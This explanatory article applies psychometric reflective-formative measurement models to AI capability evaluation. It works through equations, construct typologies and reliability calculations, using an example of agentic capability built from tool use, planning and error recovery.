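# Broad AI capabilities built from separately measured skills: the reflective-formative hierarchy

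## Constructs, items and the two directions of measurement

AI developers and outside evaluators often credit a system with a broad capability, such as scientific capability or agentic capability (carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision). They infer it by sorting test answers and task results under narrower skills, then combining the skills into an overall judgement. The reflective-formative hierarchy models this reasoning on two levels. On the lower level, each narrow skill is a hidden cause of the scores on a group of test questions. On the upper level, the broad capability is a combination of the skills.

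Both halves of the hierarchy are much older than AI testing. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) traces the lower half to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 treated intelligence as what determines people's test scores. The upper half goes back to the sociologist H. M. Blalock, who pointed out in the 1960s that some indicators instead produce the thing they indicate.

### What a score stands for

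A construct is an attribute, such as planning skill, that testers cannot observe directly and have to infer or define from what they can observe. An item is a single scored question or task, and a score is the number given for one item or a set of items. In AI, the usual set is a benchmark, which Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* as a curated selection of questions and answers for measuring a language model's performance.

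Kearns complains that researchers tend to report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. When a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, people conclude that it can reason mathematically. But users care whether the model can do mathematics in general, including problems that aren't in the benchmark, and a score can misrepresent that ability for several reasons. The test questions may have appeared in the training data (contamination), or the answer key may contain errors. Scores can also shift a lot when someone paraphrases a question or changes the names in an arithmetic problem.

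The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, gives the standard definition of measurement error as the difference between a test taker's score and their true score. The true score is the average they would earn over an unlimited number of strictly parallel versions of the test. Random error varies without a pattern, so averaging over more items and runs reduces it. Systematic error, such as the boost from contamination, shifts scores in the same direction every time, so repetition does not remove it.

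With AI agents, the random part can be large but hard to see. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of the same agent. The overall index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet the agent passed just 15 of the 32 test points in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that of 24 tasks passed at least once over five runs, only 12 were passed every time, so a single run is not enough to distinguish tasks that are passed consistently from those that are passed only sometimes.

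What counts as error also depends on the construct, so a score's accuracy can't be judged until the construct is specified. Agents run inside a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and retry rules, and some models work better with particular harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that this fit is signal for a buyer choosing a complete system, but error for someone who wants to rank models independently of the harness.

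### A running example

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a few dozen AI models on agentic capability, and treats it as a combination of three subskills: tool use, planning and error recovery. The evaluator tests each subskill with several items of its own. For planning, a model has to order ten errands around opening hours, lay out the steps of a software migration in a workable sequence, and redo a project schedule after the budget halves. For tool use, it has to pick the right function out of forty and fill in the arguments correctly. Each error recovery item contains a planted fault, such as a command that fails without a warning, and the evaluator scores whether the model notices and finds another way.

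Two steps now need justification, from the items to planning skill and from the three subskills to agentic capability. In a position paper arguing that AI evaluation is a social science measurement problem, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to spell out how a concept "either causes or is defined by observable phenomena". These are the two directions of measurement, and each has its own equation.

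If the construct causes the scores, the model is reflective:

x_i = λ_i·η + ε_i

Here x_i is a model's score on item i, and η (eta) is its level of planning skill. The loading λ_i (lambda) is the number of points by which the score on item i rises when planning skill rises by one unit. The last term, ε_i (epsilon), collects everything else that moves this particular score. Some of that is luck in the run. Some is peculiar to the item: the errands puzzle, for instance, also takes a bit of arithmetic with bus times. Every planning item has its own λ and its own ε, but they all share one η. (For items that a model simply passes or fails, psychometricians replace the straight line with a curve that links skill to the chance of passing. The direction stays the same.)

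If the construct is built up out of the scores, the model is formative:

η = Σ γ_j·x_j + ζ

The construct η has moved to the left-hand side, and Σ means the sum over all components j. Each x_j is now an input, such as a model's score for tool use, and the coefficient γ_j (gamma) sets how much that input contributes. The disturbance ζ (zeta) is the part of the construct that the inputs do not account for. The standard example is socioeconomic status, where people have high status because they are rich or well educated, rather than the reverse.

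### What changes with the direction

**Correlation.** Take two planning items, and set the variance of η to 1 for convenience. Assume that the errors have nothing to do with planning skill or with each other. Then the covariance of the two scores across the models is

Cov(x_1, x_2) = Cov(λ_1·η + ε_1, λ_2·η + ε_2) = λ_1·λ_2

because every term with an ε in it drops out. If the scores also have variance 1, this product is simply their correlation, so two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Items with positive loadings on the same skill have to correlate. If they don't, something is wrong with the items or with the idea that one skill lies behind them.

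The formative equation implies nothing of the kind. With two inputs, and a disturbance unrelated to either, the variance of the construct is

Var(η) = γ_1²·Var(x_1) + γ_2²·Var(x_2) + 2·γ_1·γ_2·Cov(x_1, x_2) + Var(ζ)

and this works equally well whether the covariance in the middle is positive, zero or negative. As Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, puts it, the model takes those covariances as given and does not explain them.

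Edwards, a critic of formative models, warns against inferring the direction of measurement from correlations among items, because low correlations may just mean that the reflective items were badly written, and inputs to a formative construct can correlate by chance. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, adds that shared wording or a shared test method can also produce correlation. So an evaluator whose planning items correlate weakly can't treat planning as formative for that reason alone, and needs an argument about what planning is.

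An indicator is an item or subskill directly below a construct. Dropping a reflective indicator makes the score slightly less precise, but the score still measures the same construct. Suppose five planning items each have a loading of 0.7 and a total variance of 1, so that skill accounts for 0.49 of the variance and error for 0.51. Averaging k such items reduces the error variance to 0.51/k. The average's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from skill, is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.51/k). Reliability is therefore 0.83 with five items and 0.79 with four.

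If agentic capability is instead defined as the plain average of the three subskills, a model that scores 80 on tool use, 80 on planning and 20 on error recovery has an agentic capability of 60. Dropping error recovery from the list raises that score to 80, though the model has not changed. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators* (2008), quote Bollen and Lennox's classic warning that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". For AI, this matters more than the loss of precision, because a developer can raise a broad capability score just by leaving out a weak skill.

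In the reflective equation, each item has its own error term, and with several items testers can estimate the size of the errors. The formative equation has no error terms on its inputs. *The error term in formative measurement models* (Diamantopoulos, 2006) shows that the ζ in this equation represents causes of the construct that the researcher left out of the model, not measurement error in the inputs.

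Taken literally, then, the formative equation requires perfect inputs. Edwards finds that hard to believe even of something as tangible as parental income, since reported income rarely matches what the parents actually earned. It is harder still to believe of agent scores when half the test points flip between runs. The errors pass straight through into the total. Write each subskill score as x_j = s_j + e_j, where s_j is the true level and e_j the error. With weights w_j, the total comes to

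Σ w_j·x_j = Σ w_j·s_j + Σ w_j·e_j

and if the errors are independent, the error variance of the total is Σ w_j²·Var(e_j). Three equally weighted subskill scores, each with a typical error of 6 points, give an average with a typical error of about 3.5 points. That is smaller, but it isn't zero, and nothing in the formative equation would tell an evaluator that it was there. The information has to come from the level below, where several items per subskill show how large each e_j is. This is a good practical reason for putting a reflective level under a formative one.

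### Two meanings of "formative"

The word "formative" covers two different claims, and researchers have mixed them up often enough that Bollen and Bauldry wrote their paper largely to separate them. (The third C of their title is covariates, ordinary control variables.)

Causal indicators produce a construct that exists apart from them. Bollen and Bauldry give an example from the 1991 General Social Survey, a large American survey. They treat three events as causes of how healthy people feel: being ill enough to see a doctor in the last year, being hospitalized or disabled in that year, and being hospitalized or disabled in the four years before it. Perceived health is a state of the person, and someone can feel unhealthy without having seen a doctor, so the model needs ζ to represent all the other causes. The γ's are causal effects, such as how much a hospital stay changes perceived health,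 and they should stay about the same whichever consequence of perceived health a researcher studies.

A composite has no such independent existence. It equals the weighted sum of its parts, with ζ = 0, and Bollen and Bauldry mark the difference by writing w for the weights in place of γ:

C = Σ w_j·x_j

They describe a researcher who combines age, sex and race into a single "demographics" variable to compare their joint influence with that of education. Nobody thinks that age causes demographics. Edwards argues more generally that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a part is not distinct from its whole. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), who object to the term "measurement model" even for causal indicators, think it obvious that the parts of a composite define it rather than measure it. Adding the parts together does not give the sum a meaning, and Kruasom notes that whoever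 builds a composite still has to argue that it stands for something.

The same name can refer to either kind of construct. "Socioeconomic status" can mean a person's real standing in society, which income and education help to produce, or an index that a statistics office calculates from income and education. Kruasom suggests asking whether the construct exists independently of the indicators and the weighting rule.

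For agentic capability, the composite answer is easier to defend. To claim that tool use, planning and error recovery are causal indicators, an evaluator would have to identify a further property of the model that those skills bring about, and it's hard to say what that would be. On the composite reading, being agentically capable just is having the skills to the required degree. (Whether such a composite can be a cause or an effect of anything is a separate dispute, for a later section.) The drawback of the composite reading is that if the evaluator omits a skill that matters, such as keeping track of a goal over a long task, the definition itself is wrong, because there is no disturbance term ζ to account for the omission.

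### Why the two levels may differ

Bollen and Bauldry recommend a thought experiment for deciding the direction of measurement. The researcher imagines a change in the construct and asks what happens to the indicators, then imagines a change in the indicators and asks what happens to the construct.

If a model gets better at planning, that is, at working out what has to happen before what, it should do better on the errands, the migration and the schedule alike. If the errands puzzle leaked into its training data and the model memorised the solution, its score on that item would go up, but its planning skill would stay the same. The influence runs from the skill to the items, which is the reflective pattern, though this remains a hypothesis. Errands and software migrations may draw on quite different abilities, in which case the correlations between the items should be too low for a single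 skill, and the evaluator ought to split planning in two.

Agentic capability behaves differently under the same test. If engineers train a model on thousands of failed commands until it recovers from most of them, its agentic capability goes up, because error recovery is part of what the term means here. Its tool use and planning may be no better than before. In the other direction, if we know only that agentic capability rose by ten points, we can't tell which items will improve, because that depends on which skill rose.

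The three skills may still go together in practice, since bigger models may well be better at all of them. A formative model allows such a correlation but doesn't require it. Data are needed to determine whether one broad capability lies behind the pattern, and a separate section covers the rival model, which assumes that one does.

Planning skill is both the construct behind its own items and an indicator of agentic capability. Wallach and colleagues note in a footnote that an indicator may itself be a latent variable, which testers have to infer from other data. Each level can be reflective or formative, so a two-level construct can take four forms.

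## Four ways to build a two-level construct

Researchers number these forms as Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003) did in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification in Marketing*. They thought their colleagues used formative models far too rarely. Each type's name gives the lower level first, so a reflective-formative construct has reflective subskills and a formative broad capability.

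| Type | Name | Direction of the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| I | reflective-reflective | broad capability → subskills → items |
| II | reflective-formative | broad capability ← subskills → items |
| III | formative-reflective | broad capability → subskills ← items |
| IV | formative-formative | broad capability ← subskills ← items |

In a **Type I** construct, the broad construct causes the narrower ones, and they cause the item scores. Williams, Edwards and Vandenberg (2003), in *Recent Advances in Causal Modeling Methods for Organizational and Management Research*, give the example of personality, when a researcher treats specific facets as signs of one overall construct. An AI example is a general ability that improves tool use, planning and error recovery together.

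Job satisfaction is a **Type II** construct if it means the combination of a worker's satisfaction with pay, colleagues and other parts of the job, and if several survey questions measure each part. Agentic capability in the running example is also Type II.

Williams and colleagues also give a reason for not connecting the items directly to the general construct. Being happy with the pay might make someone happier with a job, but ticking a box about pay doesn't. In their experience, measures that researchers call formative often work better as reflective measures of narrower constructs, which then produce the general one. Similarly, a model's planning skill contributes to its agentic capability, while its score on the errands puzzle only measures that skill.

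**Type III.** This type is odd. Jarvis's *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales* describes a formative measure of how often an insurance agent contacts a customer, which adds up contacts made for different reasons. If a researcher built a similar index of help with claims and assumed that the agent's general attentiveness drives both indices, attentiveness would be a formative-reflective construct.

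AI researchers can easily build a formative-reflective construct by accident. They might average a benchmark's law, medicine and history questions into a single score, do the same for several other benchmarks, and then look for one general ability behind the averages. If each average is only a sum of its parts, the general ability can't affect it directly. It can raise the average only by raising a component, such as the law or medicine score, so the model's arrows should run from the general ability to the components.

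In a **Type IV** construct, the measures form the components, and the components form the overall construct. Jarvis lists net profit, sales volume, new business, customer retention and customer satisfaction as formative measures of a salesperson's performance. A company that grouped them into financial results and customer relations, and then combined the two, would have a formative-formative construct. An index of an AI system's scientific output could work the same way, with experiments run and datasets released under one heading and theorems proved under another. That may be fine for counting output, but it is a poor way to measure skill because neither level separates skill from error.

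### Earlier schemes, and the profile

Law, Wong and Mobley (1998), in *Toward a taxonomy of multidimensional constructs*, had already sorted constructs by how they relate to their dimensions, which are narrower attributes. A latent construct underlies its dimensions, an aggregate construct is an algebraic function of them, and a profile construct is a particular pattern across them.

In 2001, Edwards proposed another framework, which Williams and colleagues summarise. He called a construct superordinate if its dimensions reflect it and aggregate if it is a composite of them. He also distinguished constructs that are causes of other variables in the researcher's model from those that are effects, which gives a different set of four models. For instance, personality is a superordinate cause when it is modelled as an influence on job performance.

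The 2003 typology kept the distinction that both forerunners drew at the upper level and added the direction of the arrows at the lower level. It leaves out the profile. It also leaves out Edwards's question about causes and effects, so calling agentic capability a Type II construct leaves open whether that capability can affect anything.

That second omission matters for AI. Suppose one model scores 90 on tool use, 60 on planning and 30 on error recovery, and another scores 30, 60 and 90. Both average 60. A company that wants an agent to run unattended overnight would probably choose the second model because it recovers better from errors, but the average doesn't show this difference. With a profile, the evaluator reports the pattern of scores without combining them, so no weights are needed.

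With a profile, many models can't be ranked. A model is clearly ahead of another if it is at least as good on all three subskills and better on at least one, but neither of these two models is ahead of the other in that sense. A profile also can't support common claims like "agentic capability rose by ten points this year". I still expect the profile to be the more useful report for choosing a product.

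### Choosing a direction at each level

Jarvis and colleagues wanted researchers to decide by argument, before looking at any model output, whether a construct is reflective or formative. They offered four criteria: which way causation runs between the construct and its indicators, whether the indicators are interchangeable, whether they have to correlate, and whether they have the same causes and effects. In a two-level construct, the researcher has to apply these criteria at each level.

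For the planning items, every answer points to a reflective model. As argued in the previous section, planning skill drives the scores, and items with positive loadings on one skill have to correlate. The items are also interchangeable, since the evaluator could replace the errands puzzle with one about seating wedding guests and still measure planning, provided the new puzzle draws on the same skill. The items should also share causes and effects. Anything that improves planning, such as more time to reason, should help with the errands, the migration and the schedule, and each item should predict the same things, such as success on long projects.

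The same criteria that make planning reflective make agentic capability, one level up, formative. As the previous section argued, the subskills make up agentic capability and need not correlate. They aren't interchangeable, since replacing the error recovery score with a second planning score would change what "agentic" means. They also need not share causes and effects. Training can improve one of them alone, and error recovery matters far more in an unattended job than in one where a person checks each step.

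The criteria don't all carry equal weight. Low correlations count against a reflective model, but high correlations are compatible with either model. Similarly, a lack of shared causes counts against a reflective model, but shared causes don't rule out a formative one. If tool use, planning and error recovery correlated at 0.8 and responded to the same training, an evaluator could still call agentic capability formative, but only on the basis of the first two criteria.

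Franke and colleagues argue that nobody can justify a formative construct without considering its outcomes, because its indicators must affect every outcome in the same proportions. Suppose tool use, planning and error recovery have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If one more point of agentic capability adds 2 completed tasks a week, one more point on each subskill adds 1, 0.6 and 0.4 tasks, respectively. The effects on another outcome may be larger or smaller, but their ratio must still be 5:3:2. If error recovery matters most in overnight jobs and hardly at all in supervised ones, a single composite can't represent the effects of error recovery on both.

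Researchers also dispute what the criteria classify. Chang, Franke and Lee (2016), in *Comparing reflective and formative measures*, argue that the direction, reflective or formative, belongs to a construct's relation with a particular set of indicators, not to the construct itself. On their realist view, the construct exists whether or not anyone tries to measure it. They cite market orientation, a company's attention to its customers and competitors, which researchers can measure reflectively as a culture or formatively as a set of behaviours. This view seems right for planning skill but fits a pure composite less well, since a composite consists only of its parts and the rule for combining them.

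### How often researchers choose wrongly, and what it costs

Jarvis and colleagues reviewed all 1,192 constructs with multi-item measures that four leading marketing journals published between 1977 and 2000, and judged 29% to be misspecified. Jarvis writes that in the vast majority of those cases, the researchers had defined the construct as formative but modelled it as reflective. Podsakoff, Shen and Podsakoff similarly reviewed 257 constructs in research on business strategy. Chang and colleagues report that review's misspecification rate as 69%, though other accounts give 62%.

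The 2003 paper also used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which researchers generate artificial data from a known model and check how far an analysis's estimates are from the true values. The data came from formative constructs, but the analysis treated those constructs as reflective. Jarvis reports that estimates of one construct's effect on another were off by as much as 555%, and that in some conditions the analysis missed a real effect up to 19% of the time. A 2005 follow-up by the same three researchers, which Chang and colleagues quote, found estimates up to 400% too high or 80% too low.

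These figures are less alarming than they look, because an unobserved construct has no natural unit and the size of a coefficient depends on the scale the researcher picks. Suppose that in one analysis agentic capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each point adds 0.2 percentage points to a model's success rate. In another analysis the standard deviation is 4 points, and each point adds 0.5 percentage points. The second coefficient is 150% larger, but in both analyses a model one standard deviation above average gains 2 percentage points.

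Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas made this objection in 2012. According to Chang and colleagues, the two found that the apparent bias disappeared when they compared standardized coefficients, which express effects in standard deviations. Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff replied that unstandardized coefficients are the proper basis for comparing findings. *Design Effects on Findings in Simulations Comparing Formative and Reflective Measurement Specifications* discusses the same exchange, starting from the 2003 warning that even one misspecified construct can have "very serious consequences".

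Chang and colleagues object more fundamentally that simulations of this kind always draw their data from a formative model, which guarantees that the reflective analysis does worse. When they generated data that both models fitted equally well, the reflective analysis gave less biased estimates and was better at detecting real effects. This result applies only to data that fit both models.

*Reconsidering the implications of formative versus reflective measurement model misspecification* reports two large simulation studies in which reflective models of formative data mostly failed the usual validation checks. In the models that passed, the misspecification did little harm. The paper concludes that journals are unlikely to have published many models with the arrows reversed, which is hard to reconcile with the 29% that Jarvis and colleagues found. Part of the gap may be that Jarvis and colleagues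 compared each model with the researchers' own definition of the construct, while the simulations tested whether the data would reveal the error.

But a researcher can also pass the checks by throwing indicators away, and this danger survives the whole dispute over coefficients. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a set of scores hang together. For k standardized scores with an average correlation of r, it is

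α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Suppose tool use and planning correlate at 0.7, and error recovery correlates at only 0.1 with each. The average correlation is 0.3, and alpha is 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, which most researchers would consider too low. If the evaluator drops error recovery, alpha rises to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. The scale now looks much better, but it no longer covers one of the three skills that make up agentic capability.

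In *Construct Measurement and Validation Procedures in MIS and Behavioral Research*, MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Podsakoff tell researchers not to judge the formative dimensions of a broader construct by their internal consistency. Jarvis recommends test-retest reliability instead, which for an AI agent means repeating the same tests and comparing the scores. An evaluator who publishes only an agentic score doesn't estimate structural coefficients, so for AI, losing a subskill is a more serious risk than getting those coefficients wrong.

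### Subskills that don't fit neatly

The typology assumes that the evaluator knows what the subskills are. Suppose an evaluator of software agents replaces tool use with coding, and half the coding items test debugging and half test design. The evaluator may not know whether coding is one reflective skill.

The correlations can help here. Let items 1 and 2 test debugging and items 3 and 4 test design. If a single skill lies behind all four, each correlation is a product of two loadings, so

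r_12·r_34 = λ_1·λ_2·λ_3·λ_4 = r_13·r_24

Now suppose the two debugging items correlate at 0.6, as do the two design items, and every mixed pair correlates at 0.2. The left side is then 0.36 and the right side is 0.04. A single coding skill with independent errors can't produce that pattern, but two moderately related skills can.

The evaluator could then make debugging and design reflective skills of their own, define coding as their average, and average coding with planning and error recovery. That looks like a third level. If coding is a pure composite, though, the extra level collapses:

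agentic capability = (debugging + design)/6 + (planning + error recovery)/3

This is an ordinary Type II construct with four subskills, and "coding" is just a name for two of them. The grouping still affects the weights. A model that scores 90 on debugging, 70 on design, 50 on planning and 30 on error recovery gets 53 under this formula. If the evaluator instead weights the four skills equally, the model gets 60.

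Another difficulty arises when one skill requires another. Error recovery, for example, depends on tool use, because a model usually has to call another tool to recover from a failed command. In the superordinate models that Williams and colleagues describe, the broad construct is the only source of correlation among its dimensions, so two subskills cannot be directly linked. Aggregate models do not constrain those correlations, so Type II can allow for the link.

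When one skill affects another, a skill's weight no longer gives the full effect of improving that skill on the average. In the original example with three equal weights, suppose each additional point of tool use adds half a point of error recovery. A 12-point gain in tool use then raises error recovery by 6 points and the average by 6 points. Multiplying the tool-use gain by its weight of one third gives only 4 points, because it leaves out the gain in error recovery.

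The dependence can also make an item meant for one skill measure another. If a model identifies the planted fault and the right fix but gets the arguments of the replacement command wrong, it fails an error recovery item because of poor tool use. The evaluator can reduce this problem by making the replacement command trivial to call, or by scoring the diagnosis separately from the repair. If a skill is strictly necessary, a weighted sum also gives credit for other skills that the model can't use without it. For example, a model that scores 90 on planning and 0 on both tool use and error recovery still averages 30.

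Some skills may fit neither direction. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) point out that test scores can also depend on partly overlapping cognitive processes. For example, debugging and design both involve reading code, which could make their scores correlate even without a general coding skill. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argues more broadly that real data will often violate what both reflective and formative models imply. An evaluator who suspects such overlap in coding could test code reading separately and check how strongly debugging and design scores still correlate among models that read code equally well.

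## The reflective-formative model in equations, with a worked example

Writing both levels together takes one extra subscript. Let i stand for the subskill and j for the item, so that x_23 is a model's score on the third item of subskill 2. The reflective level is

x_ij = λ_ij·η_i + ε_ij

and the formative level is

C = Σ w_i·η_i

where C is the broad capability. If the subskills are causal indicators of C and not its parts, γ_i replaces w_i and the equation gains the disturbance ζ. Van Riel, Henseler and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating hierarchical constructs using consistent partial least squares*, call the version without ζ a "composite of common factors", a common factor being a hidden cause that several items share. They describe it as the most frequently used kind of two-level construct in the social sciences.

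C combines the true skill levels, which nobody observes. What an evaluator can publish is the same combination of subskill scores. If x̄_i is a model's average over the items for subskill i, ε̄_i is the average error on those items, and every item has the same loading λ, the published total is

Ĉ = Σ w_i·x̄_i = λ·C + Σ w_i·ε̄_i

The last term is the error that passes from the items into the total.

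### What the data can test

The lower level is easy to contradict with data. Three subskills with four items each make 12 items and 66 correlations between pairs of items. The model must reproduce those correlations with only 15 parameters: 12 loadings and three correlations among the subskills. That leaves 51 independent ways the data could contradict it. Suppose every loading is 0.7 and the subskills correlate at 0.6. Two planning items should then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a planning item should correlate with a tool use item at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294. If the errands puzzle instead correlated at 0.45 with all the tool use items, it would be a poor measure of planning.

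Adding C changes none of these predictions, because C has no items of its own and the formative equation is compatible with any correlations among the skills. A model that weights the three skills equally will fit the data as well as one that gives tool use 80% of the weight. The scores can't show which model defines agentic capability correctly, or whether both omit a fourth skill, because these are disputes about what the term should mean.

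The model becomes testable once the evaluator claims that C accounts for the subskills' effects on other variables. Let y_k be an outcome, such as the share of overnight jobs that an agent completes, and suppose that y_k = β_k·C plus an error. The effect of subskill i on outcome k is then β_k·w_i. Three subskills and two outcomes give six effects. The model has four free numbers (three weights and two β's, minus one because C's unit is arbitrary), which leaves two restrictions. These are the equal proportions described in the previous section. If the evaluator fixed the weights in advance, only the two β's are free and there are four restrictions.

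Franke and colleagues ran this kind of test on survey data about corporate citizenship. They combined a company's legal, economic and philanthropic conduct into one construct and used customer loyalty, business performance and employee commitment as outcomes. All three components had statistically significant weights, and one standard fit index was 0.98, which indicates good fit. But chi-square, a measure of misfit that should be close to its degrees of freedom if the model is right, was 15.62 with 6 degrees of freedom. When they let economic conduct affect the outcomes directly, chi-square fell to 3.36 with 4 degrees of freedom. Economic conduct had not been affecting the three outcomes in the same proportions as the other components, and this was not visible in the weights or the fit index.

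The test is weak if the two outcomes measure the same thing, because anything that affects one will then affect the other in proportion, and the composite will pass almost automatically. In data on 331 films, Franke and colleagues combined the drawing power of the stars, director and producer into a composite. It passed when the outcomes were the number of cinema screens in the first and second weeks, but failed with VHS and DVD rentals, because star power had a smaller effect on VHS than on DVD. By the same reasoning, two similar coding benchmarks would be a weak test of an agentic composite, and a coding benchmark paired with the completion rate for overnight jobs would be a better one.

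### Why ζ needs two effects

A model is identified if enough data would determine a single value for each of its unknowns. The causal version, C = Σ γ_i·η_i + ζ, is not identified on its own. If C has no effects in the model, ζ does not affect any score, so an evaluator could give ζ any variance without changing the model's predictions.

Bollen and Bauldry work through what happens as outcomes are added. Take the completion rate for overnight jobs as the only outcome, and let it set the unit of C, so that y_1 = C + ε_1. Substituting for C gives

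y_1 = Σ γ_i·η_i + (ζ + ε_1)

A regression recovers the γ's and the variance of everything in the bracket. If that variance is 0.5, ζ might contribute 0.4 and ε_1 0.1, or the other way round, and we can't tell which from any amount of data on y_1.

Now add another outcome, say the ratings that engineers give the agent's work on a different set of jobs, with y_2 = β·C + ε_2:

y_2 = Σ β·γ_i·η_i + (β·ζ + ε_2)

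Dividing a subskill's coefficient in this equation by its coefficient in the equation for y_1 gives β. If ε_1 and ε_2 are unrelated, the two brackets have only ζ in common, so their covariance is β·Var(ζ). With β = 0.5 and a covariance of 0.15, the variance of ζ must be 0.3, which leaves a variance of 0.2 for ε_1.

The outcomes can also be direct signs of the construct. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the example of job performance. Its components are task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues, and its reflective indicators are a manager's overall judgments of the employee. Psychometricians call this a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes".

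Once ζ is identified, data can show that it isn't zero. In Bollen and Bauldry's health survey, the MIMIC model had a chi-square of 1.66 on 2 degrees of freedom, while a version with exact composites had 140.09 on 1 degree of freedom. People's sense of their own health was evidently more than a weighted sum of their doctor visits and hospital stays.

The calculation is valid only if the two errors are unrelated and neither outcome affects the other. If the agent ran in the same harness for both outcomes, any quirk of the harness would enter both brackets, and the evaluator would mistake it for a missing ingredient of agentic capability.

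The size of ζ also depends on which outcomes the evaluator picks. In the corporate citizenship data, where the outcomes correlated at 0.26 on average, the listed components accounted for 79% of the construct's variance. In the film data, the listed components accounted for 11% or less when the outcomes correlated at 0.83 or above. The comparison is loose because the constructs differ, but the pattern is roughly what the equations imply, because ζ has to be larger the more two outcomes share beyond the subskills. An estimate of ζ is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of agentic capability the list of subskills misses.

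An exact composite avoids all of this, since it has no ζ to estimate. The rest of the section uses one.

### Three correlated subskills

Suppose tool use, planning and error recovery have four items each. Every item has a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.7, the true skills correlate at 0.6, all errors are independent, and the weights are equal.

**Subskill reliability.** The average of four such items has a variance of 0.6175, of which 0.49 comes from skill and 0.1275 from error, so its reliability is 0.79.

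**Composite reliability.** For simplicity, the composite is the sum of the three subskill scores; their average would have the same reliability. The true parts of any two scores have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294, and each of the three pairs enters the variance of the sum twice. The true variance of the sum is therefore 3 × 0.49 + 6 × 0.294 = 3.234. The errors are independent, so their variances add to 3 × 0.1275 = 0.3825. Dividing the true variance by the total variance gives a reliability of 3.234/3.6165, or 0.89.

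This is a special case of a formula that Mosier (1943), in *On the Reliability of a Weighted Composite*, worked out at the US Social Security Board:

reliability of Ĉ = 1 − Σ w_i²·Var(x̄_i)·(1 − r_i) / Var(Ĉ)

where r_i is the reliability of subskill score i. The numerator of the fraction is the error variance of the total.

**Cronbach's alpha.** Because of the errors, the observed subskill scores correlate at 0.294/0.6175 = 0.476, less than the 0.6 between the true skills. With three scores, the formula for alpha then gives 3 × 0.476/(1 + 2 × 0.476), or 0.73.

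Alpha is lower than the composite's reliability because it counts as error the part of each skill that the other skills don't share. Of the 0.49 that is true variance in a subskill score, 0.294 is common to all three skills and 0.196 belongs to that skill alone. In the sum, the common part comes to 9 × 0.294 = 2.646, or 73% of the total variance. The unshared parts come to 3 × 0.196 = 0.588, or 16%, and error makes up the remaining 11%. An evaluator who reports alpha as the reliability is therefore counting the 16% as error, although it consists of real differences in skill between models.

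### The same subskills without the correlation

If the true skills are uncorrelated and everything else stays the same, the covariances disappear, so the true variance of the sum drops to 3 × 0.49 = 1.47, while the error variance is still 0.3825. The composite's reliability is 1.47/1.8525, or 0.79, but alpha across the three subskill scores is exactly 0. Mosier gives the general rule that when components are uncorrelated and count equally, the composite's reliability is the average of the components' reliabilities.

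| | Skills correlate at 0.6 | Skills uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of each subskill score | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reliability of the composite | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Alpha across the three subskill scores | 0.73 | 0 |
| Alpha across all twelve items | 0.86 | 0.65 |

An evaluator who relied on alpha in the right-hand column would discard a usable score, because alpha reflects agreement among the subskills, not the reliability of a formative composite. Van Riel and colleagues reject alpha for composites on the same grounds, since correlations among the components do not measure how much random error the components contain. They use a simplified version of Mosier's formula instead.

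In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) describe reliability as how consistent scores would be if someone repeated the measurement, so the investigator has to decide what would change in a repetition. For a composite, they keep the components and change the items within them. Here, the evaluator would write four new items each for planning, tool use and error recovery. Alpha across the subskill scores fits a different repetition, in which the evaluator draws three new skills from a larger pool. That would make sense if the three were only a sample of many possible agentic skills, but not if agentic capability is defined as these three.

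The last row of the table shows a common compromise, which is also too low. Lee and Harris recommend stratified alpha for tests with several content categories. To compute it, the tester calculates alpha within each category, works out the error variance each alpha implies, and adds up those variances. In this example, stratified alpha comes to 0.89 and 0.79, exactly the composite's reliability. Rae, in *A note on using stratified alpha to estimate the composite reliability*, proves that the two are equal under conditions the example meets, including equal loadings within each subskill. They differ when those loadings are unequal.

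Negatively correlated skills would make the composite even less reliable than uncorrelated ones. Skills could correlate negatively if, for example, the training that improved models' planning tended to damage their tool use. At a correlation of −0.3 between each pair, the composite's reliability would be 0.61, lower than that of any subskill, because real differences in skill would partly cancel in the sum while the errors would not. A composite of two components is certain to be at least as reliable as the less reliable one only if the two don't correlate negatively. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores*, which Qingping He wrote in 2009 for England's exams regulator, repeats the claim without that condition.

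### How item errors reach the total

The composite has higher reliability when the skills correlate, but it is no more precise. The average of the three subskill scores has an error variance of 0.3825/9 = 0.0425 in both columns of the table, so the typical error is 0.21. Reliability is higher in the left-hand column only because the models' averages are further apart when the skills correlate.

On a leaderboard, the gap between two models has a typical error of 0.21 × √2, or 0.29, if their errors are independent. The models therefore have to differ by about 0.57 to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level, which is 0.9 of a standard deviation of the composite scores in the left-hand column. Many pairs of neighbouring models would be closer together than that, even with a reliability of 0.89. The standard error is the better number to print beside a model's score because, as Lee and Harris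 note, it depends much less than a reliability coefficient on the particular group of test takers.

The formula for the error variance also shows where items are worth paying for. With n_i items for subskill i, each with error variance 0.51, the error variance of the composite is

Σ w_i²·0.51/n_i

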